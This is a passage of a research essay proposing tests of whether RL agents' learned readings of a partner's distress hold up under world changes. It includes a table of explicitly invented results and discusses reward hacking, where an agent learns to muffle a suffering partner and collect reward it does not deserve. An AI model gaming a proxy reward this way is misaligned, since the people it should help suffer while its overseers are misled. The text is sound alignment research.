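The agents should keep learning in these worlds, each from its own reward, and the researcher should score them at the start and at the end. The first score shows how well their earlier learning carries over, and the second shows what they have since learned from their rewards. This matters most for hiding, because an agent usually has to try MUFFLE before it learns that doing so increases its reward.

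If Byrnes is right about the updating dilemma, an updated reading should cope better with new appearances and new concepts, but worse with silent distress and hidden signs, because the cry detector labels those wrongly. If one of the two learned readings did better than the other in all five worlds, the dilemma would be less serious than he thinks, at least for simple learners.

### Three measures

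The first measure is the reading error. The researcher plays the same recorded episodes to every agent and averages the size of the difference between its reading and the truth:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lvert \hat d_n - d_n\rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments, and $\hat d_n$ is the number the agent's reward uses in place of the true distress $d_n$. Because the episodes are the same for every agent, an agent can't affect this score by choosing where to go.

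The second is the partner's true welfare during the agent's own episodes, $W = 1 - \bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the partner's average distress. A partner that never suffers scores 1.

The third is the gap between the reward the agent received and the reward it deserved, meaning what it would have got from the true state for the same behaviour:

$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t^{\text{received}} - r_t^{\text{deserved}}\big)$$

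Here $T$ is the number of steps. If $w = 1$, the costs cancel and $G$ is how much the agent underestimates its partner's distress, on average, in the situations it gets into. So if $E$ is small and $G$ is large, the agent's reading of distress is good in general, but the agent spends its time in situations where the reading is bad.

The following numbers are invented. They show what results might look like at the end of training in the altered worlds, with $w = 1$ throughout for simplicity:

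| Change and reward (invented results) | Reading error $E$ | Partner's welfare $W$ | $W$ with true-state reward | Undeserved reward $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New appearances, updated reading | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Decoys, innate cue | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.87 | −0.25 |
| Hiding action, updated reading | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Richer world, frozen reading | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
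| Silent distress, updated reading | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

With new appearances, the partner does almost as well as under the true-state reward, so a researcher studying only this kind of change could safely use that reward.

The agent with the innate cue gets less reward than its partner's true state warrants, because it is also penalized for the apparent distress of dolls and loudspeakers. Its partner suffers because the agent spends so much time responding to these objects.

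The result for the hiding action is the most worrying. The agent has learned to muffle, the partner is much worse off, and the agent gets a lot of reward it doesn't deserve. A researcher who had checked only the reading error would have missed this, because the reading is nearly as accurate on the recorded episodes as it was for new appearances.

In the richer world, the agent reads its partners' distress poorly, but the undeserved reward is close to zero because the errors cancel out on average. The agent overestimates distress when its partners are playing and underestimates it when they have the new illness. This pattern would suggest that the concepts had changed while the predictor stayed the same.

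The learned reading of silent distress is poor, but replacing it with the true state would raise the partner's welfare by only 0.03 in this world. Something else is therefore limiting both the agents that use the learned reading and those with the true-state reward.

### Bad readings, weak perception and weak policies

An agent may fail to help a suffering partner for at least three reasons. Its world model may not have registered the injury. The model may have registered it, but the drive didn't respond. Or the drive may have responded, but the agent didn't know what to do.

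To separate the first two, the researcher can train a diagnostic predictor to predict the true distress from recordings of the world model's activity. The agent never receives this predictor's output. If the diagnostic predictor can detect a silent partner's pain and the drive's own predictor can't, the world model contained the information and the attachment is at fault. If neither can detect it, perception is probably the problem. The two predictors should have the same simple form, because a large diagnostic network might infer the injury from traces that the world model had never combined into a concept.

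It also helps to check whether the agent could have known its partner's true state. If the partner gets hurt in another room and leaves no evidence, the agent has no way to find out. Researchers can roughly estimate how much the agent could find out by having a person play the game with the agent's limited view, or by training a separate network on the agent's observations.

Scripted agents can help show whether a trained agent has a weak policy or a wrong reward. The researcher can write one agent that always helps and another that always muffles, then calculate what each would earn under the trained agent's reward. In the earlier example, the reward based on the cry was −0.25 for HELP and −0.10 for MUFFLE. If the trained agent averages −0.60, it is doing badly even by its own reward and may just need more training. If it averages −0.10 while its partner suffers, it has learned its task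 very well and the reward is wrong.

Agents with the true-state reward make the remaining cases easier to settle. They have the same senses and learning algorithm, so if they also fail to help, a bad reading can't be the whole explanation. But they will have had different experiences, so their world models may differ too, and the researcher should therefore run the diagnostic predictor on every group.

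### Existing environments that could host the test

The row of five squares in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* is a good starting point. It already has versions with and without a learned reading, and the paper links to its code. Training takes a million steps with a very small network, so a researcher can run many repetitions. Many would be needed, because 20 runs with an untrained decoder gave an average survival time that was uncertain by about 800 steps either way. Reducing this uncertainty to 200 steps would take 16 times as many runs, or about 320.

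Several of the changes would be easy to make there. The partner's expression is five numbers, so a threshold on one of them could serve as the innate cue, and a picture showing the numbers for hunger could be a decoy. A slightly different expression network would give the partner a new appearance, and a curtain would hide its face. The agent would also need a limited view and a world model that predicts its observations. The richer world is the hardest part, but adding a second need, such as thirst, that produces some of the same expressions as hunger would at least force the agent to separate two conditions it had treated as one.

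Bussmann and colleagues' experiment has a different advantage, which is that the robot can already lose sight of the cat. The researcher would have to stop the program from constructing the cat's point of view while the cat is out of sight. Instead of disappearing at once, a harmed cat would also have to stay in the grid, where it would limp and sometimes cry. A toy cat could then serve as a simple decoy.

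Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's boulder world, where an agent clears another player's path, already includes new layouts after training and a reward predictor that stops learning when the caregiver leaves. It would still need a partner whose condition the agent has to infer. Li and colleagues' world models learn from camera images and have much more room for unexpected concepts, but a researcher would have to add a partner to their tasks.

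### How far the results would carry

Small worlds make attachment look easier than it is, because a predictor has few wrong concepts to attach to when partners vary only in their energy. The five-square world might produce an excellent reading that would fail once partners could also be tired, bored or in love. A failure there would be more informative than a success, provided the diagnostic predictor showed that the information was available.

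The learning algorithms may also differ from the brain's in ways that matter. Byrnes's theory relies on reflexes that direct attention and on predictors that learn only at certain moments. An agent without these might fail where a child would succeed, or succeed for reasons that don't apply to children. A researcher could add these mechanisms one at a time and see which errors go away, which would also directly test Byrnes's proposal.

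Passing the test shows only that a reading is robust to the five changes. A researcher whose agents fail will naturally adjust the cry detector or the time of freezing and try again. After enough attempts, the true state has shaped the reading through the researcher's choices, even though no agent in the learned arms ever received it as a reward. Evolution adjusted innate drives in much the same way, so this isn't unrealistic, but it makes a pass less convincing. One remedy is for a colleague to design a sixth change and keep it secret until the researcher has finished adjusting.
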